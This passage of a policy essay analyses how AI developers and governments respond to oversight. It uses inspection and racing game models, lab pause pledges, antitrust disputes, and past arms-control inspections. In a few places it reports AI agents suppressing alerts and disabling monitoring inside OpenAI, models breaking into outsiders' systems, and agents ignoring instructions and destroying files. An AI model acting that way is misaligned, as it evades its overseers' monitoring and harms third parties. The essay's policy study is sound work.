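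OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. He also said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is a fair complaint about consistency, since Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems too, but it isn't much of a defence of OpenAI's monitoring.

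Unlike the federal directive or OpenAI's own decision, the lawsuit gives both sides a chance to test the evidence. OpenAI can challenge the allegations before a judge, who will have to give reasons, and the losing side can appeal. That protects companies from an official with a grudge, and it may give the public a much fuller account of what happened. But the state sued four months after the attack, no court has ruled yet, and filing a lawsuit doesn't by itself restrict any model. By the time a court rules, OpenAI will probably have replaced every model in the complaint several times.

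California sued OpenAI even though the state benefits financially from AI investment. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A government can evidently act against a company that contributes to its revenue, at least after a widely known accident.

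However, the suit may make developers more guarded. Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as a research report in which it found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Congress reduced a similar problem in transport by barring the NTSB's reports from lawsuits for damages, while leaving victims free to gather the underlying facts. A comparable rule for AI evaluations would also need to let plaintiffs gather the underlying facts. Otherwise, companies could put evidence beyond a court's reach by giving it to an evaluator.

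## Why developers comply or resist

California's lawsuit and the EU's fines will change what developers do only if the companies expect them to cost more than complying would. Complying with a safety rule usually means a delay, which hurts a company most when its competitors don't have to wait.

### The inspection game

Game theorists use a simple model, the inspection game, to study when someone obeys a rule that an inspector can only partly enforce. Suppose that a rule requires a developer to complete certain safety tests before it releases a model. If the company skips them and nobody notices, it gains *g*, the extra profit from an early launch. An inspector examines the release with probability *q* and, having done so, detects the violation with probability *d*. The company then loses the gain and pays a penalty *F*. Its expected profit from breaking the rule is

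(1 − *qd*) × *g* − *qd* × *F*.

Obedience brings no extra profit, so a company that cares only about money complies when this sum is below zero. That happens when

*q* × *d* > *g*/(*g* + *F*).

In an invented example, a developer with a turnover of $50 billion could gain $2 billion by skipping the tests. The EU's maximum fine, 3 per cent of turnover, would be $1.5 billion. The company would therefore comply only if *q* × *d* exceeded 2/3.5, or about 0.57.

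Now suppose the inspector examines every model but its test catches only half the violations. If the company cheats, it is equally likely to gain $2 billion or lose $1.5 billion, so it makes $250 million on average. More inspections can't deter it, because the inspector already examines every model. The regulator needs a better test or a fine above $2 billion, which is 4 per cent of turnover. If the inspector could examine only half the models, the fine would have to exceed $6 billion, or 12 per cent.

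These figures probably overstate the strength of enforcement. A developer whose violation is discovered four months after launch has already earned four months of sales. If it could keep half of its $2 billion, *q* × *d* would have to exceed 0.8. Three per cent is also the maximum EU fine, and a regulator may detect a violation without punishing it. The Belfer Center found only one case of binding government action among its 211 adverse findings. Most of those findings probably didn't involve a broken rule, so this isn't an enforcement rate, but it wouldn't lead a company to expect severe penalties.

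### Reputation, lawsuits and staff

A violation can cost a developer much more than the fine. If the developer would also lose $1 billion in business, $500 million in damages and $500 million from valuable staff leaving, *F* rises to $3.5 billion and the required *q* × *d* falls to 0.36. The test that catches half of violations would then deter the developer if the inspector examined at least 73 per cent of releases. But customers and staff can react only to violations they hear about, so keeping a finding confidential removes much of this extra deterrence.

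An accident can expose a violation that no inspector found. If skipping the tests brings a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the company $10 billion, the expected loss of $1 billion halves the gain from cheating. With the original fine, the required *q* × *d* then falls from 0.57 to 0.4.

Staff can also affect a company's conduct before it breaks any rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes using recruitment to put pressure on competitors. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own strategy, but it is plausible in an industry with so few qualified researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea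 but worries that candidates may praise the practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies an exaggerated view of its importance.

The inspection game assumes that the developer knows when it is breaking the rule, but many dangerous faults are unknown to the company that built the model. A large penalty might encourage such a company to search for them, or discourage it from looking for anything it would have to report. The game also leaves out false alarms, which matter because a developer that expects punishment even when it obeys has less reason to obey. In fuller versions, the inspector makes choices too. Since inspections cost money, it may inspect less once everyone complies, which makes cheating worthwhile again.

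The model also treats *g* as fixed, but the profit from an early launch depends on what competitors do.

### Two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, have similar models almost ready. Each can wait for thorough tests or launch at once. The table gives their profits in billions of dollars, with A's first. The numbers are invented.

| | B waits | B launches at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
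| **A launches at once** | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

If developer B waits, developer A earns $8 billion by launching and $6 billion by waiting. If B launches, A earns $4 billion by launching and $1 billion by waiting. Whatever B does, A earns more by launching, and the same is true of B. So both launch and earn $4 billion each, although they would have earned $6 billion each if both had waited. The difference may come from expensive repairs to rushed models and the customers those models frighten away. Each developer would accept a rule that bound both of them, but would refuse to wait alone.

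A promise to wait changes nothing if neither company can enforce it. With an enforceable rule, how much each company gains by breaking it depends on whether the other obeys. Company A gains $2 billion by breaking the rule if B complies, but $3 billion if B breaks it too. With a fine of $1.5 billion, the *q* × *d* needed to deter A rises from 0.57 to 0.67 if B breaks the rule. Lax inspection of one developer therefore makes the other harder to deter.

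A company might also oppose a common rule. If A was far enough ahead to expect $7 billion from a race, it would have no reason to settle for $6 billion under the rule. And if a third developer outside the rule could take enough business to cut A's and B's profits to $3 billion each, both would prefer to race. Amodei says that only a few months usually separate American developers, and that their lead over Chinese ones seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. If he is right, few American companies have a lead large enough to make a common rule unattractive. But American developers could lose their shared lead if a long delay didn't bind Chinese ones.

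Lawsuits and lost customers can change what companies choose to do, even without any rule. If launching early brings an expected loss that reduces the profits in the table, both companies still launch when that loss is below $2 billion. Above $3 billion, each waits even if the other doesn't. Between $2 billion and $3 billion, each waits only if it trusts the other to wait. In that range, an evaluation body could help without fining anyone, by giving each company reliable evidence of what the other was doing.

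### Promises of access

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. That November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, a larger group of companies that included Meta supported government testing of new models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer that had given Britain's AI Safety Institute anything close to pre-release access. Access improved later that year, when Anthropic shared Claude 3.5 Sonnet early and OpenAI let the British and American institutes test o1.

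The promises had set no deadline, terms or penalty, so the companies lost little by breaking them. This can't be the whole explanation, since the companies eventually gave most of the access even though no law required it. The institute was also new, and working out how to share an unreleased model safely was probably difficult.

Meta seems more willing to accept scrutiny when it has some control over it. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. A year later The Next Web called Meta the last major holdout from pre-release testing by the US government. Yet Meta had already let METR examine its internal models, with a say over what METR disclosed, and in September it signed the White House Accord, which let it choose its own auditor.

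Anthropic's relations with UK AISI worsened in September 2026, when the company withheld a model from the institute before release for the first time, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Similar American organisations did get access to the model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave no confirmed reason. UK AISI had recently published an account of Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic was retaliating.

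A request from the US government may be a better explanation. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked both companies later that month to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

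If that is accurate, it might also explain the Mythos 5.1 decision. However, UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release only a week earlier, so officials either allowed exceptions or finished some reviews in time for UK AISI to start testing. *AI Round-Up* (2026), from the London law firm Fladgate, treats the Mythos decision as Anthropic's own. UK AISI has since published results for both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so its loss of access was temporary, but it missed the chance to warn people before launch.

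In the inspection game, a developer that withholds a model reduces *q* without breaking any rule. OpenAI's evaluator agreements of November 2026 probably reduced *d* in a similar way, because they gave less access than Altman had promised.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready, even if competitors didn't pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

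The two-developer game helps explain this change. A company with a long lead can wait and still launch first. Without that lead, a company that waits may get the table's $1 billion while a less careful rival gets $8 billion. Defenders of the change argued that one company could achieve more by supporting outside audits and legislation. The change still weakened the case for relying on voluntary rules, because Anthropic made the promise before it was costly to keep and dropped it as competition grew, and no outsider could prevent that.

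In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, and that it would help build systems for a credible pause. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI instead said that democratic governments had to set the rules, rather than private companies acting alone. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical article by a software developer, notes that Anthropic's slowdown pledge that month applied only if every rival did the same. The author had called it "a pledge that never has to be kept".

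On 30 November, however, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, without requiring anything from its competitors. WPXI reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with progress on safety. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, a six-week delay loses about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year earlier.

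Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. Anthropic had also disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, as part of a warning to investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches accepts that some delay probably happened, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

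Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement. A major stock index was adding the company that day and index funds had to buy its shares, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay. But the price gives little sign that they considered it expensive.

Anthropic also said that whenever a new model advanced the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. It wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. One would expect this from a company that can tolerate a short wait alone but would accept a much longer one only if its competitors had to wait too.

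### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI published its own argument for common rules on the same day. *People must remain in control of the future* says that in September the company had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards, and asked for shared standards so that careful companies wouldn't fall behind.

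OpenAI gave no figure for the cost. It was also under pressure to pause after the Hugging Face attack and further incidents in which its agents had gone where they shouldn't. Another accident could have cost OpenAI more than the delay did. The pause is therefore good evidence that a frightened developer will stop for a while, but weaker evidence of what a developer would do after a year without incidents.

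Developers' complaint that they don't know what competitors are doing deserves to be taken more seriously. OpenAI took a small step by publishing its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though it considers the figures commercially sensitive. If other developers did the same, each would have a rough idea of how fast the rest were progressing. They would still need someone to check the figures, and perplexity wouldn't show whether a competitor had skipped its safety tests.

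### Are existing incentives enough?

*Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg thinks developers don't need an agreement. He argues that users won't want agents that ignore their instructions, and that a company may have to pay for harm its system causes. Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security without asking anyone else to wait. Zuckerberg also wants more independent evaluators.

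In terms of the two-developer game, he claims that an unsafe launch costs a company more than $3 billion, so the company will wait whatever its competitors do. This may well be true of faults that customers notice. If an AI agent ignores instructions and destroys a business's files, the business will probably cancel its subscription, so the developer has a strong reason to prevent such faults.

The argument is weaker when the victims aren't customers or can't identify the cause of the harm. It is weakest for a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an early launch has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The total expected harm is $10 billion, but a company worth $500 billion has an expected loss of only $500 million. If launching early earns the company $2 billion, it still profits, even though the total expected harm is five times what it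 earns.

Meta's delay doesn't settle the question, since outsiders don't know what the company would have earned from an earlier release or whether the model was otherwise ready. The break-ins of summer 2026 are evidence against Zuckerberg's view, because OpenAI and Anthropic already had customers, reputations and legal risks to worry about, and their models still attacked outsiders.

### Why companies ask for rules

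A developer that asks for regulation may sincerely fear its own product. Amodei recommended a testing and auditing system to the US Senate in 2023, when Anthropic was a much smaller company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had little reason to flatter the company. In explaining his departure, he said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

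Developers who call for a slowdown may be sincere and still have a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to accept that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A common limit on speed could help the leader by making it harder for others to overtake it.

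The best-supported commercial explanation for why developers accept oversight is that they want to bind their competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators unilaterally but made limits on the rate of progress conditional on industry-wide coordination. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he considers regulation the most effective method because it would cover companies that refuse to cooperate voluntarily. OpenAI's request for shared standards follows the same logic. This motive is self-interested, but the public could still benefit, since the two companies in the table need a rule that binds every developer.

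Developers may also comply to protect themselves from lawsuits, but this motive is harder to establish. A developer that had passed an official test could tell a jury that it had done what the government asked, and a federal law that displaced state laws might prevent some cases. California's lawsuit gives OpenAI an obvious reason to value such protection. But Mowshowitz notes that Amodei opposes broad pre-emption of state law, which counts against this explanation in Anthropic's case. A good test of any company would be whether it supports a clause like the one ARI proposes, under which complying with federal rules would not shield a developer from liability.

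The most damaging accusation is that large companies want rules that new ones can't afford. The American Conservative says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That would be $200 million a year, which few start-ups could pay. A law that required every developer to undergo evaluation on that scale would strongly protect the largest ones from new competitors.

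The financial thresholds in Anthropic's proposed federal framework would exempt start-ups until they grew. The accusation therefore seems weaker against a public law with generous exemptions than against rules that the leading developers write themselves. Charging companies in proportion to their revenue would weaken the accusation further.

### The antitrust dispute

American antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down, even for safety. In the two-developer game, both companies do best when they jointly delay their products, which can look a lot like a cartel to customers.

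Amodei's September essay asked the government for a "narrow waiver" that would permit certain conversations about safety. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, objected within days. He said that when companies asked for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, "everyone should be deeply suspicious", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought such companies were asking for barriers against new competitors. Ferguson said this was his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic.

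A month earlier, Ferguson had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). This makes his suspicion more understandable. If new companies can enter the market more cheaply, established ones have more to gain from keeping them out, and customers have more to lose from a joint slowdown. But the competition he cites as evidence of a healthy market also means that a careful developer can lose business by waiting alone, which is the problem Amodei wants to solve.

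The companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for weeks and didn't need an exemption to talk about it. Antitrust experts told reporters that existing law allows some coordination to prevent catastrophes, and several cited an earlier statement by the antitrust authorities that permits companies to share information about cybersecurity.

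Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because they could have different kinds of cooperation in mind. Two companies that exchange details of a dangerous flaw aren't restricting what either can sell. A proposed contract between OpenAI and Anthropic seems legally safe too. Fladgate reports that each company would test the other's commercial models for weaknesses and promise not to keep the other's data. But an agreement not to train a more capable model before March is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

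The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat an agreement to slow development as one to restrict output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. Existing exceptions offer only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for example, lets qualifying joint ventures defend their benefits in court and can limit damages, but it doesn't make every agreement legal. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, not just conversations between companies.

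The White House Accord may have given the companies some informal antitrust protection, since it provides for regular meetings to set safety standards. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) compares this to a soft antitrust waiver but thinks the administration could still threaten the companies with enforcement. Trump had earlier threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against developers that tried to slow AI down. The day after the signing, Ferguson disclosed that the FTC was already investigating several of the signatories. Even a friendly administration couldn't protect them completely, because smaller competitors, customers and state attorneys general can bring their own antitrust cases.

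A statute that imposed the same tests on every frontier developer would avoid most of this difficulty. Each company would delay a release because the law required it, and would not need a promise from its competitors. Congress could also exempt narrowly defined safety agreements, provided that a government official attended the meetings and there was a public record of what the companies agreed. Smaller developers could then see whether a supposed safety standard was being used to keep them out.

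## When governments accept inspection

Congress could make every American developer submit to the same tests. No authority can compel governments in this way, so an international evaluation body could enter a country only with its government's consent. If the government later shut the inspectors out, other states would have to decide whether to punish it, which would also do them some harm.

### Two views of treaty compliance

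Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers with long experience of government, argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states keep most of their agreements most of the time. States negotiate treaties to suit their interests and can decline to sign the ones that don't. After signing, officials follow the rules partly because reconsidering every decision would take a lot of time and effort, and partly because they think states should keep their word.

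Chayes and Chayes argue that few treaty violations are deliberate. The treaty may be vague, or the government may lack the money and staff to carry it out, or the necessary changes may take years. Under an AI treaty, for example, a ministry might fail to report a serious incident because the text never defined one, or because nobody there could recognise one. Punishment wouldn't solve either problem, so Chayes and Chayes recommend clearer rules, technical help and regular reviews. They add that states seldom impose sanctions because doing so is costly.

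George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is indeed high, but largely because states sign treaties that require little of them. They call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it.

Suppose ten states agree to have no more than 100 missiles each. If each had planned to build only 90, all ten comply but the treaty prevents no missiles. If each had planned to build 300, and nine stop at 100 while one builds all 300, compliance falls to 90 per cent but the treaty prevents 1,800 missiles.

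A deep treaty also makes cheating more profitable. In another invented example, a state gains $1 billion a year by cheating. The other members notice after a year and withhold benefits worth $1 billion a year for two years. The state loses more than it gained, so it has no reason to cheat. Under a deeper treaty, it might gain $5 billion a year by cheating and have benefits of $2 billion a year to lose. Two years of punishment would cost it only $4 billion, so the other members would have to withhold benefits for three years. If inspectors exposed the violation after six months instead, the state would gain only $2.5 billion, and two years of punishment would be enough.

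A high rate of compliance fits both arguments. To distinguish between them, researchers need to know what a state would have done without the treaty, or what it did when its interests changed after it signed. They also need to know whether violators complied more after receiving help or only after threats.

Researchers have tried to settle the first point for an International Monetary Fund rule under which governments promise not to restrict payments for foreign trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted the rule imposed fewer restrictions than others. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that governments tended to accept it if they were already inclined to comply, and that much of the apparent effect disappeared once she allowed for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then used a different statistical method and still found an effect. Some of the compliance therefore seems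 to reflect which governments accepted the rule rather than the effect of accepting it, but it is unclear how much.

The rules for oil tankers are more informative about enforcement. Ronald Mitchell showed in 1994 that crews widely ignored limits on discharging oil at sea, where hardly anyone could see them. But nearly all owners obeyed a later rule to fit separate tanks for ballast water, despite the expense. Port officials and insurers could easily check for the tanks, and a port could detain a ship without them. This supports Downs and colleagues, because a costly rule worked when violators could expect a penalty. It also supports Chayes and Chayes, because better drafting solved a problem that larger fines for unseen discharges might not have.

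### North Korea's waste sites

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but didn't let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) begin inspections until 1992. North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors' samples suggested several operations, so it might have had more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite photographs showed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that seemed to hold waste from this work.

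In February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's director general, demanded a "special inspection" of both sites. North Korea replied that they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear programme, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty. The UN Security Council only called on it to reconsider. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

The next year, the United States offered fuel oil and two reactors in exchange for a freeze on plutonium production. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years but never got to examine the waste. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

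The inspectors had detected a discrepancy and asked for the right evidence, so vague wording or a lack of capacity can't explain this refusal. North Korea had more to lose by showing them the evidence than by refusing, and China, its neighbour and main trading partner, opposed sanctions. The 1994 deal got inspectors further than the Security Council had, but only by paying North Korea to stop something it had already promised not to do.

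### Iran suspends cooperation

In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme and unusually broad inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States nevertheless left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later, and in February 2021 it withdrew the extra access it had given inspectors.

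On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties, partly because it hadn't explained traces of nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. On 2 July Iran's president put into force a law suspending cooperation with the agency. By then Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. Iran and the agency agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran abandoned the arrangement after UN sanctions returned. At the start of 2026 the agency still couldn't verify what had happened to the uranium.

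Iran accepted a far-reaching agreement and kept it while it received something in return. After 2018 it had less reason to comply, and after June 2025 it could also fear that a precise account of its uranium would help an enemy find the material. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack. Whether or not the accusation was fair, other governments could conclude that an honest declaration might make them less safe. A state with secret data centres could likewise worry about listing them.

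### The protocol that the United States rejected

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union violated it by running a very large weapons programme. In the 1990s the treaty's members began to negotiate a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations.

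On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States couldn't accept the draft, even with amendments. He argued that inspections wouldn't catch a determined cheat and would put defence research and business secrets at risk. The others didn't go ahead without the United States.

Mahley's technical objection was serious. A vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant, and a state can destroy a small culture and later grow a new one. But his government also had its own research to protect. In September *The New York Times* reported on secret American biodefence projects, including one that had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. American officials considered this work legal, though inspectors from other countries might not have agreed.

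This decision supports Downs and colleagues, but it doesn't appear in compliance statistics. The United States didn't violate the protocol, because the protocol never came into force. Statistics that count only violations of existing treaties leave out the inspections that states refused in advance.

### Why nobody requests challenge inspections

On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member that suspects another of cheating demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in that country. The accused state can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over what the inspectors see, but it can't refuse outright. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority vote within 12 hours.

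No state has ever used its right under the Chemical Weapons Convention to demand a search of another state's territory. Britain seemed to have a good reason to in March 2018, when it accused Russia of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal with a nerve agent, less than six months after Russia had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons. Britain asked the convention's inspectors to identify the poison, which they did, but it didn't ask them to search for the source in Russia. Presumably it thought Russia could clean a small laboratory before they arrived. A search that found nothing would have helped Russia deny the accusation.

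Accusers may also hesitate to reveal how they got their information, or worry that the accused state will demand an inspection in return. The United States, which helped write the rules, passed a law in 1998 that lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's routine inspections have been much more successful than its challenge inspections, which a member can request if it suspects another of cheating. No member has ever requested one. By July 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes, under inspectors' supervision. Routine inspections follow a schedule, so nobody has to accuse anyone to start one. An AI agreement that relied on one government to accuse another might go unused, as challenge inspections have.

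### Americans at the gates of Votkinsk

In December 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to let American inspectors live beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow. Up to 30 of them could watch its gates day and night and check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. The arrangement was part of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Soviet inspectors got the same rights at a plant in Utah. Each side could also visit other listed sites at short notice.

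The inspections compromised the military secrecy that the Soviet Union had treated as essential for decades, but they served a larger Soviet interest. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles, while the United States destroyed 846. In return, the United States removed missiles from Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted to spend less on the military.

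The Americans had originally demanded inspections "anywhere, anytime". When the Soviets seemed willing to agree, the Americans dropped the demand because their own intelligence agencies and defence contractors didn't want Soviet inspectors. The final treaty listed the places inspectors could visit and precisely described what they could do there. In 1990 the two sides quarrelled over an X-ray machine at Votkinsk meant to distinguish permitted missiles from banned ones. They worked out a procedure and kept the treaty.

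By mid-1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed all the missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, but by then inspectors no longer had the right to check. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

### When inspection worked

| Decision | What inspection threatened | What the state gained by accepting | What refusal cost |
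|---|---|---|---|
| **North Korea refuses, 1993** | A secret supply of plutonium | Very little | A mild resolution, followed by an offer of aid |
| **Iran suspends cooperation, 2025** | The location of its uranium | Very little, once sanctions relief had ended | The return of UN sanctions |
| **The United States rejects the protocol, 2001** | Defence research and business secrets | Inspections of others, which it thought ineffective | Almost nothing |
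| **Britain requests no challenge inspection, 2018** | Britain's accusation, if inspectors found nothing | Britain was the accuser | Nothing |
| **The Soviet Union accepts, 1987** | Military secrecy | The removal of American missiles and equal rights to inspect | The treaty itself |

Inspection lasted when each side kept getting something it valued and could withhold its own cooperation if the other cheated. That threat is a form of enforcement, so the missile treaty fits Downs and colleagues' theory better than its reputation for cooperation suggests. But Chayes and Chayes are right that even rivals can settle some disputes with a better procedure, as the dispute over the X-ray machine showed.

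Inspectors also did better when their task was narrow. Missiles are large, so inspectors can count them and watch them being destroyed. AI looks more like biology, because the same model can help a hospital and an army, and a developer can copy its weights in secret. Governments may therefore resist inspections for the reasons Mahley gave, unless technical verification methods let them prove facts that are less sensitive.

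### The White House and Britain's testers

No treaty entitles Britain to test American models, but its voluntary arrangements worked well enough until the summer of 2026. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 in September, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to the model. The institute said no organisation outside the United States had access, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

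There is fairly good evidence that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American authorities test new models first. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, Politico based its 24 September report on two anonymous sources, a senior US official and another person familiar with the matter, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic also said when it announced Mythos 5.1 that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners, as enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports. This makes it more likely that an American restriction explains that decision too.

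The senior official explained that the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. That is sensible for a model that is good at hacking, and a delay of a few days might do Britain little harm. But the accounts mention no time limit. If the American testers were short of staff or money, the British testers might not get the models until after the public release, when it would be too late to warn anyone.

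On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately commented. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He described weeks of talks with the US government and developers to "retain access" to powerful models before release.

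Narayan's announcement didn't make clear how much access Britain had recovered. Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model, and the reported request didn't mention Google. The Indian Express noted that the announcement didn't name all the models being tested. UK AISI's later results for Anthropic and OpenAI models suggest that cooperation resumed, but they don't prove that UK AISI always gets models before release. Narayan said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

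The White House only had to ask two companies, without breaking an agreement or openly refusing an inspection. The companies then had to choose between disappointing British testers and annoying their own government. Anthropic had already been made to disable two models in June after an American directive, so even a request probably carried a lot of weight.

### American oversight without foreign inspectors

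The United States is open to some government control of AI. In July 2026 The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* reported that developers would need explicit government approval for which partners get their most capable cyber models, though a White House official insisted that participation was voluntary. On 9 October Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, which The Straits Times took as a sign that his opposition to binding rules might be weakening.

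When the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called in September for a "single set of global principles and standards", Trump dismissed any suggestion of worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. He also said that superintelligence had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it", which is consistent with his opposition to global regulation if he wants Americans to do the monitoring.

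American officials can reasonably defend this position. A foreign inspector might learn how to attack American systems or pass a valuable training method to a competitor. An international body might also include governments that care more about slowing the United States down than about making AI safe. The 2001 biological weapons decision suggests that these concerns can outlast any one president, though Trump expresses them more bluntly than most.

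### The dialogue with China

Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in September to start what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China described talks with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share best practices for testing, and keep human judgement in control. The talks would also set up a direct channel for the two countries to warn each other of serious incidents, according to *Trump's Treasury Secretary* (Mint).

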